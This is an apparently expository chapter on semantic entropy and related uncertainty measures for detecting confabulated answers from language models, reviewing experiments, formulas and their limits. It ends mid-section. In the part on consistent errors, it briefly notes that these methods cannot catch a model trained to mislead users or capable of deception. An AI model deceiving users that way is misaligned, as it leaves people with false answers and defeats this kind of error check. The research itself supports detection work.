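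The best score's AUROC was 0.759 when the encoder was trained with wrong answers to the same question. It fell to 0.705 when answers to other questions replaced them, and to 0.650 with neither, which is below the untrained encoder's 0.679. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered the AUROC only to 0.742.

These results are good evidence that the comparison matters, but weaker evidence that the trained encoder groups answers as people would, because AUROC measures error detection and not agreement with human grouping. Hoche and colleagues also didn't test a general language model as the judge, which Farquhar and colleagues preferred for short answers. The encoder still needs a threshold whenever a method requires separate groups. With one such method, the AUROC ranged from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7. Hoche and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for the main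 results to avoid tuning it on the test questions.

The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question form one group. That is reasonable if the question asks for the capital of Australia, but not if it asks for any continent, since "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct but mean different things. Training on such questions would pull the two answers together, and a model that named all seven continents equally often could look as if it always gave the same answer.

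The assumption doesn't cover pairs of wrong answers, which never appear in training as either matches or opposites. In the running example, the encoder would have learned to separate Canberra from Sydney and from Melbourne, but it would not have been trained directly to separate Sydney from Melbourne. Merging those two would lower the entropy from 1.16 to 0.88 bits. Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder learns sameness rather than truth, so it should handle wrong answers too. They give the example of two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, which scored 0.98. That single pair shows that the encoder can group matching wrong answers, but it doesn't test whether the encoder separates different ones.

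### When a date and a year are the same answer

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which no comparison could be right for every purpose. The question was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of three sampled answers, one was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so requiring entailment in both directions split the answers into two groups. The entropy is 0.92 bits, whereas a single group would give 0. The method wrongly flagged the answer as a likely *confabulation*, meaning an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary.

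The three answers agree for someone who wants to know roughly when British satellite television went digital, but the year alone doesn't show whether a contract signed in September 1998 came before the launch. The question is worded the same in both cases, so a grouping rule that uses only the text can't account for the asker's purpose. The researcher has to decide how much precision matters and write that into the rule.

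A looser test can merge the date with the year. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into single claims, then counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule puts 1998 and 1 October 1998 together, but it is not transitive, so the grouping can depend on the order of the answers. For example, a third answer of 3 June 1998 is compatible with 1998 but contradicts 1 October 1998. If 1998 comes first, the algorithm above puts all three answers in one group, and the entropy is 0. If 1 October comes first, 3 June starts a second group, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

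The medical prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026) groups answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, whatever their level of detail. That suits a question about the general kind of treatment, but it could hide a serious disagreement about which drug to give. The paper acknowledges that several groupings of the same answers may be valid. It is therefore best to define sameness before looking at the results, since a researcher could otherwise choose whichever grouping makes the model look more or less certain.

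### Rules that are too fine or too coarse

A rule that is too fine makes the model look less certain than it is. If the rule separated the three one-word Canberra answers from the four sentences, the shares in the running example would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The top share would drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and the entropy would rise from 1.16 to 1.85 bits. A rule that is too coarse has the opposite effect. If it merged Sydney with Canberra, the top share would be 0.9 and the entropy 0.47 bits.

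Drawing more samples doesn't fix either error, because the rule makes the same mistakes on new answers. False splits also distort the corrections for unseen answers, which use the number of groups with one member. If the rule wrongly put answer 4 in a group by itself, there would be two such groups instead of one, and the estimated chance of an unseen answer would rise from 10% to 20%. McCabe and colleagues point out that false splits raise the entropy estimate and small samples lower it. These effects can partly cancel, so a plausible entropy doesn't prove that the groups are right.

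The kind of grouping error depends on the answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude 4.5 judged an entailment model's groups and people reviewed its verdicts. The entailment model was 94% accurate, and most of its errors were putting refusals that meant the same thing in different groups because they were worded differently. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 94% audit in support of using language models to group answers. If this is the same audit, the figure measures the entailment model's accuracy, and Claude only helped check the groups.

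### Checking a rule against people

To measure both kinds of error, a researcher can have annotators mark pairs of answers as the same or different under a written definition. The annotators should see the question but not the rule's result. Several people should label each pair, because a rule can't be expected to match labels that people themselves disagree on. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had three annotators judge entailment in 55 pairs of problem-solving steps and used the majority judgment as the correct label.

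The usual measure of agreement between annotators is *kappa*, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 90% of pairs as the same, and they agree on 90% of pairs. Chance alone would give 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44.

The share of answer pairs on which a grouping rule agrees with a human can overstate how well the rule works. If nine out of ten answers mean the same and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs match. A rule that puts all ten in one group agrees with a human on 80% of the pairs but misses the one answer that differs. Reporting two error rates avoids this problem: the share of matching pairs that the rule separates, and the share of different pairs that it merges. In this example, they are 0% and 100%.

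The test by McCabe and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. On questions whose answers fell into several groups, the small entailment classifier matched the human's judgement on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o mini on 84%. On questions where every answer meant the same, the only possible error was a false split, and the classifier wrongly separated 11% of pairs while GPT-4o mini separated 20%. The larger model was worse at recognising agreement, at least with that prompt and those questions.

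A classifier that groups one set of answers accurately may be less accurate on another, so researchers should check it again when they change the model, the type of question or the temperature. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, their classifier's accuracy fell from over 92% to 61% on 100 hand-checked cases. Many of the answers had become strings of words from the source passage with no clear meaning to compare.

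## Measuring uncertainty with semantic entropy

Once a grouping rule has sorted the samples by meaning, semantic entropy takes one more line of arithmetic. The *count-only* form treats each group's share of the samples as its probability. If n_c of the N answers fall in group c, then

SE = −Σ (n_c / N) × log₂(n_c / N), summed over the groups

For the ten answers about the capital of Australia, the three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to the 1.16 bits given earlier. Counting the ten wordings separately gave 3.32 bits, so the other 2.16 bits came from differences in wording.

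The score is 0 when all the samples agree and log₂ N when no two do. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output, divides the score by that maximum to get a value between 0 and 1. For the running example, that value would be 0.35.

The *probability-weighted* form also uses the model's token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group, then divides by the total for all the sampled strings:

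P(c) = Σ p(s | x) over sampled strings in c / Σ p(s | x) over all sampled strings

SE = −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c)

A string that appears twice should count only once in these sums. Otherwise a probable answer would be weighted twice, by how often it appears and by its high probability.

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has probability 0.8, a three-token answer has probability 0.51 and a twelve-token answer has 0.07. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for both answers. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

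Suppose the adjusted values average 0.6 for the seven Canberra answers, 0.45 for the two Sydney answers, and 0.3 for the one Melbourne answer. The group totals are 4.2, 0.9 and 0.3, so the normalised probabilities are 0.778, 0.167 and 0.056. The entropy is 0.94 bits, lower than the count-only figure because the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens in its rarer answers.

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, the two forms performed about equally well. That is convenient because the count-only form is the only one that works when just the model's text is available. Researchers still use both as baselines, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), another detection benchmark, uses the weighted one.

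### From the first version to the *Nature* experiment

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 as a way to predict whether a model's answer is right. They tested it on models from the open OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the largest model's ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 groups when its answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77.

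Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. The best sampling temperature was 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety to reveal disagreement and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Their formula differed from the current one. It averaged the surprise of the K groups without weighting them by probability:

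SE ≈ −(1/K) Σ log₂ p(c)

With the running example's shares as the probabilities, this gives 2.05 bits, which is more than the maximum possible entropy for three groups (log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits). The result is too high because the single Melbourne answer counts as much as the seven Canberra answers. Farquhar and colleagues' larger study, published in *Nature* in June 2024, uses the weighted sum instead.

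For that study they ran six open models on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. This made 30 combinations of model and task, with 400 test questions per set. For each question they drew ten samples at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, plus one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's answer. GPT-4 then marked that answer against a reference. They compared semantic entropy with three other scores:

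| Score | How it works | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Measures disagreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.790 |
| Asking the model | Shows the model its own samples and asks whether its answer is true, after up to 20 solved examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Uses the probabilities of the strings and ignores their meaning | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | Predicts correctness from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

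The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. Asking the model worked better with larger models, so Farquhar and colleagues expected it to become more competitive as models improved.

They also measured how accurate a system would be if it declined to answer the questions with the highest uncertainty scores. Semantic entropy performed best on this measure too.

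These figures come from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and may not hold for newer models. Farquhar and colleagues also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

The study concluded that confabulations, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, made up a large part of the errors. The evidence was that semantic entropy, which can detect only confabulations, beat a classifier that could in principle learn to detect any kind of error. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the classifier learned from 400 examples per set and may have been weak.

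### Checking the claims in a long text

A biography makes many claims, and two accurate biographies of the same person may have few claims in common. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the new sentence may be about the person's career where the old one was about their family. Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into single factual claims.
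2. For each claim, the language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, a grouping rule sorts the three new answers and the original claim, and the entropy of those four is the question's score.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose a biography gives Leeds as someone's birthplace. When asked three times where the person was born, the model answers Leeds, York and Hull. Including the original claim, Leeds makes up half of the four answers and York and Hull a quarter each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. If all three new answers were Leeds, the entropy would be 0.

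The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 claims, and Farquhar and colleagues marked 45 of them false by hand. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they used the count-only form of semantic entropy. Unlike the open models, GPT-4 often declined to answer, so they set the entropy to its maximum when more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

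Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true. But after the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful were removed, one of those two methods left slightly more accurate claims than semantic entropy did. Poorly targeted questions were the main source of error.

The sample is also small. With 45 false claims, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, or more if the claims within a biography tend to be right or wrong together. The method takes a lot of computation too, since 18 new answers per claim comes to 2,700 for 150 claims.

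### Answers that are close but not the same

Semantic entropy counts two answers as either the same or different. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that this puts "apple" as far from "granny smith" as from "house". Their method, kernel language entropy, uses degrees of similarity between answers instead.

It starts with an N × N table of similarities between the answers, with 1 for identical meanings and 0 for unrelated ones. Dividing every entry by N makes the diagonal add up to 1. The uncertainty is then the entropy of the table's eigenvalues λ, which take the place of the group shares:

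KLE = −Σ λᵢ × log₂ λᵢ

Physicists call this quantity the von Neumann entropy. If the table has a 1 for every pair in the same group and a 0 for every other pair, the eigenvalues equal the group shares. In the running example they are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and seven zeros, which gives the same 1.16 bits as before. Semantic entropy is therefore a special case of this quantity, as Nikitin and colleagues prove.

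The two methods give different results when answers partly agree. In the BSkyB example, strict grouping separated the year from the full date and gave an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the year and the full date had a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 0.91, 0.09 and 0, and the entropy would fall to 0.43 bits. The researcher then has to decide how similar the answers are instead of whether they match.

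Nikitin and colleagues get their similarities from an entailment model. They treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that the model scores as closer in meaning. One version models heat flowing through this network and counts two answers as similar if heat starting at one would readily reach the other. A time setting controls how far the heat spreads. Across 60 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, the method improved on semantic entropy overall. It needs the same samples and entailment checks, and the extra matrix arithmetic takes almost no compute.

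Graded similarity can also hide a contradiction. The general sentence encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested gave contradictory sentences an average similarity of 0.91. If a model split evenly between two such sentences, the entropy calculated from that similarity would be 0.26 bits instead of 1. *SAGE* (2026) addresses the problem by extracting each response's final answer and reducing the similarity of responses whose final answers differ. One setting controls the reduction, which ranges from none, making the method the same as kernel language entropy, to complete, treating responses with different final answers as wholly unlike.

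### Using raw scores instead of probabilities

When all the samples agree, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy are both 0, so neither can rank one unanimous answer above another. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish such cases using logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities.

Raw scores contain information that the probabilities lose. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have the same probabilities as three tokens with scores of 12, 11 and 10, because only the differences matter. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level is informative, since higher scores can indicate that a model has had enough training on similar material. They define the energy of a group c as

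E(c) = −(1/N) × Σ (average score of the chosen tokens), summed over the answers in c

A lower energy means more confidence. Suppose all ten samples agree on each of two questions, with an average token score of 20 on the first and 14 on the second. Semantic entropy is 0 for both, but the energies are −20 and −14, so the second answer is more doubtful.

Ma and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on a Chinese set of factual questions and on TriviaQA. Semantic energy raised the AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points in all four combinations, from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. On the questions where every sample agreed, semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.50, while semantic energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than guessing but would still misrank at least a third of the pairs.

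Training may explain the modest gain. Adding 10 to every raw score changes no probability, so it doesn't affect the usual training objective. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores behave like energies only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise a model. The method also requires access to those scores, which rules out most commercial models.

### Predicting the entropy from one pass

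Drawing five to ten samples per question takes roughly five to ten times as much compute as drawing one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by predicting semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on a set of questions and save its hidden state for each one. They also draw ten samples per question at temperature 1, compute the count-only entropy and label it high or low. A simple linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the hidden state. Training requires no correct answers, because the labels come from disagreement among the model's sampled answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model per question. It can even use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

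The probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. Some of the highest values may overstate the probes' ability, because one dataset contained many yes/no questions. These tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe could score well just by recognising that type of question.

Another experiment is better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

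Kossen and colleagues tested whether these probes detect wrong answers better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. The two did about equally well on the kinds of question in their training data. On other kinds, the entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model. One possible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on the world and on imperfect reference answers.

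The probes still performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They suit a system that has to screen every question with little compute and can draw more samples when the probe predicts high entropy. Because they learn to predict disagreement among samples, they will tend to miss the same wrong answers that semantic entropy misses.

### Small models with near-certain tokens

Mudgal reported in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (September 2026) that very small models can show little uncertainty at every token even when their sampled answers vary widely. He tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. In 32 of 35 test conditions, the average entropy of the token probabilities was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers.

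In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D to a question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which have a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. This exceeded a threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered B.

These two measurements are hard to reconcile. Mudgal says that each token in such answers had a probability above 0.999. If D had that probability, the chance that at least one of five samples would differ from it would be less than 0.5%. The token probabilities and the samples therefore probably came from different prompts or settings, but Mudgal doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence that token probabilities are useless in small models.

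It shows that sampling can reveal disagreement that reported token entropy misses. Passing uncertain questions to a larger model raised accuracy from 15% to 65% in the best case. This was the most accurate of the five approaches in 13 of the 35 conditions, while using the small model alone was the most accurate in 11.

The accuracy figures are noisy because each condition had only 20 to 50 questions. Before any questions went to a larger model, one model scored 70% on a set in one condition and 40% on the same set in another. Some of the gain may also come just from consulting a better model. Sending the same number of randomly chosen questions to the larger model would have shown how much semantic entropy contributed.

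The method failed completely with Gemma3-1B. The model repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and didn't trigger a call to the larger model.

### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish consistent errors from consistent correct answers. If all ten samples had named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the entropy would be 0, as it would if all ten had named Canberra.

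Farquhar and colleagues write that their method "does not guarantee factuality", because it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. They say it can't detect misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic errors of reasoning, or false answers from a model whose training has led it to mislead users. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that semantic entropy offers no protection against a model capable of deception.

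Such errors can be common. In tests by Ma and colleagues, when all of Qwen3-8B's samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions and 25% of the TriviaQA questions. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, is a particularly hard case. In *The Confidence Manifold* (February 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on these questions for Qwen2-7B. For three other models of up to 7 billion parameters, it was between 0.55 and 0.60. They attribute this to the models confidently repeating the misconceptions, so that their answers show what they have learned to say but not whether it is true.

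The test may somewhat understate how well semantic entropy works. Cho and colleagues used right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, not answers the models had written. Semantic entropy normally gives each question a single score, so it cannot directly rank one supplied answer above another.

A classifier trained on Qwen2-7B's hidden states, with answers labeled right or wrong, reached 0.94 on the same questions. The hidden states therefore contained information that the model's samples did not show. But classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on most other question sets, and for one model they did worse. The advantage also disappeared on ordinary questions, where asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard sets, about the same as reading its hidden states.

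Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They counted an error as consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones.

The low figures follow partly from the definition. Errors selected for perfect agreement have an entropy at or near zero, and no right answer can have a lower one than zero, so a score close to 0.5 or below is almost inevitable. The useful lesson is how the two kinds of error combine. If a fraction w of the wrong answers are consistent, the overall AUROC is

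w × (AUROC for consistent errors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for inconsistent errors)

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the two values were 0.46 and 0.88. If a quarter of the errors were consistent, the overall figure would be 0.78, close to the average in the *Nature* study. If three quarters were consistent, it would be 0.57, close to the TruthfulQA result. The method can therefore look good or nearly useless depending on the mix of errors in the test.

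The mix of consistent and inconsistent errors may change as models grow. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If a small model made 30 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large model made 10 of each, the large model would be more accurate. But semantic entropy could detect at most half of the large model's errors, compared with three quarters of the small model's.

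Sampling a model more times won't expose an error it always makes, but using a different model might. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B consistently made. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's hidden states. Adding this classifier to a similar one for the first model improved the detection of consistent errors in every case they tested. On SciQ, for example, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

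### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Few published tests apply semantic entropy to models that reason before they answer, and even fewer apply it to the leading commercial models of 2026. The evidence above comes mostly from older or smaller open models, so its AUROC figures should not be assumed to hold for current systems.

The count-only form works unchanged for a reasoning model if each sample includes fresh reasoning, so ten samples require ten full runs. The weighted form may add little, because the reasoning can make whichever final answer follows it nearly certain to be generated. Every sample then gets nearly the same weight, so the result is almost identical to the count-only entropy.

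In one small test, Ma and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode for the Chinese questions and scored only the answers, not the reasoning text. Semantic energy again did better than semantic entropy.

The more extensive evidence concerns agreement among wrong answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) with reasoning mode on and off. The same trained model runs in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions.

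Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers

In the running example the wrong answers are Sydney, Sydney and Melbourne. One of the three possible pairs matches, so C is 1/3.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Reasoning also makes the models more accurate, so the rise might have come from a change in which questions they got wrong. To check this, Althoubi restricted the comparison to questions that each model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. C still rose in all nine comparisons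 that had enough questions.

Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. A reasoning model may therefore make far fewer mistakes, but those it still makes may be harder to detect by looking for disagreement. Althoubi didn't report how well semantic entropy itself separates right from wrong answers in the two modes, so we don't know how much harder detection becomes.

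Token probabilities may not solve this problem. When the 8-billion-parameter model gave its final answer a high probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a similar reversal in reasoning models that also take images. The entropy of the final answer detected errors worse than chance, while the entropy of the reasoning text detected them with an AUROC of 0.79. These are all token-level measures, so neither result directly tests semantic entropy.

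Althoubi cites a 2026 study in which Ding drew 50 samples per question from commercial models. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA-Diamond question, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and is no longer among the leading models. The 48% is a rough figure because the samples came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version.

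## Telling ignorance from questions with several right answers

Correct answers can vary as much as wrong ones. A model asked to name one of Jupiter's four largest moons might answer Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto a quarter of the time each. The semantic entropy is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, although every answer is right. A model that doesn't know which moon of Jupiter is the largest might guess evenly among the same four. The entropy is again 2 bits, but three quarters of the answers are wrong because only Ganymede is right.

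*Aleatoric uncertainty* is spread in the correct answers themselves, which more knowledge would not remove. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model doesn't know. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both with one equation. If q is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, then

−Σ q log₂ p = −Σ q log₂ q + Σ q log₂(q / p)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy of the true answers. The last term is the epistemic part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one. The table applies the equation to the moons, treating all four names as equally good answers to the first question.

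| Question | Model's answers | Entropy of the answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of the four largest | 25% each | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 100% |
| Which is the largest? | 25% each | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 25% |
| Name one of the four largest | Europa 97%, the others 1% each | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 3.0 bits | 100% |

As the last row shows, this definition assigns high epistemic uncertainty to a model that strongly prefers one correct answer, even if the model knows the other three correct answers and is never wrong.

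If a question has only one right answer, high entropy is a reliable sign of ignorance, because it means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy is a less reliable sign of knowledge, but it usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question may have several right answers, no calculation that uses only the model's answer distribution can determine the model's epistemic uncertainty. The distribution might match the true distribution exactly, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model gives least often. With K possible answers, that answer has probability at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty would be at least log₂ K bits. Separating ignorance from the presence of several right answers therefore requires further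 information, such as the model's answers to a reworded question.

### Tests on questions with several answers

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) is an early benchmark for this problem. It has 2,042 questions with several right answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and the model has to list them all. On questions of general knowledge, the entropy of each answer's first token had an average AUROC of 0.68 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.75 on questions with one answer. The AUROC for agreement among five sampled responses fell less, from 0.81 to 0.79.

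Agreement may still have worked because the model had to give a full list. A model that has learned the names of all three judges can list them every time, so its responses agree. If it had to name just one judge, it could give three different answers across responses.

Tomov and colleagues tested that harder case with questions that ask for one answer out of several. They used questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, a set in which many questions have more than one reading. They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They measured how well several scores ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, using a metric interpreted like AUROC.

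Across six open models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, but 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. Disagreement among three different models did no better, falling from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.50 on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty scores tended to be higher where epistemic uncertainty was lower.

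These results depend on treating Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet it scores as highly uncertain on this test. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in other text collections, but they acknowledge nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. The study is good evidence that entropy can't measure how far a model's answers are from a spread-out target, but weaker evidence that entropy can't flag wrong answers.

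### Scores that are too high or too low

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., April 2026) tested the detection of wrong answers more directly, using three versions of each of 539 questions. The first version has a single right answer. The second has several and asks for any one of them, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking what it means.

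They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the most doubtful answers removes all the wrong ones first, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. All 16 scores did worse, on average, when they had to deal with more than missing knowledge:

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
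|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several right answers. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N right answers, each gets a probability of only 1/N, so a correct answer looks as doubtful as a guess among N options. For two of the smaller models, however, some scores did slightly better with several right answers than with one.

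Uncertainty scores are too low for underspecified questions because models tend to stick to one reading. For example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model always answers for the 1967 film, every sampled answer is Holloway and the entropy is 0. In the study, models almost never responded with a clarifying question, and their answers to underspecified questions got lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers did.

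The poor results on underspecified questions are partly due to the grading, which counted every answer as wrong unless the model asked for clarification. This penalised scores that correctly indicated the model would give the same answer again. A smaller test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, found the same decline.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can to some extent detect ambiguity in a question when asked to look for it, but often don't mention it when asked only for an answer. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

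### Clarifying the question and resampling

If ambiguity causes the spread, settling on one reading should remove it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, built a method on this idea. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) adapts it to meaning groups, where it works as follows:

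1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question.
2. The model under test answers each version the same number of times.
3. The entropy of all the answers pooled together is the total uncertainty.
4. The average entropy within each version is the epistemic part.
5. The total minus that average is the part due to ambiguity.

Suppose a model answers the *Jungle Book* question ten times for each film. If it always answers Holloway for the 1967 film and Johansson for the 2016 one, the pooled entropy is 1 bit and the average entropy for each film is 0, so the whole bit is due to ambiguity. If it answers with each actor half the time for both films, the pooled entropy and the average are both 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty is due to ambiguity.

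The split assumes that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from unclear questions. But the request to name one of Jupiter's four largest moons is clear and still has four right answers. Because there is nothing to clarify, the method would attribute all 2 bits of uncertainty to ignorance.

The method also needs good clarifications. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* warns that a generated clarification may leave some of the ambiguity in place. A clarification may also change the question. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film, which is clear but no longer about the snake, the subject of the original question. They require a clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question.

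Tang and colleagues point out that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the question. A model that has information about only the 2016 film has no second answer to give, however ambiguous the question is. Their method prompts the model to list all plausible answers and, for each one, to write a clarification of the question that should lead to it. The method then asks each clarified question several times and keeps an answer only if the model gives it often enough.

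In seven of the 12 combinations of four models and three sets of ambiguous questions and database requests, this method was better than the alternatives at recovering the right answers a model could give. Its advantage shrank with larger models, for which a single request to list all plausible answers worked well. Tang and colleagues called a question ambiguous for a model only if the model could reliably give at least two of its right answers. By that standard, most earlier methods of detecting ambiguity did little better than guessing. Like semantic entropy, their method can't screen out errors that a model makes consistently.

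### Having a second model read the answers

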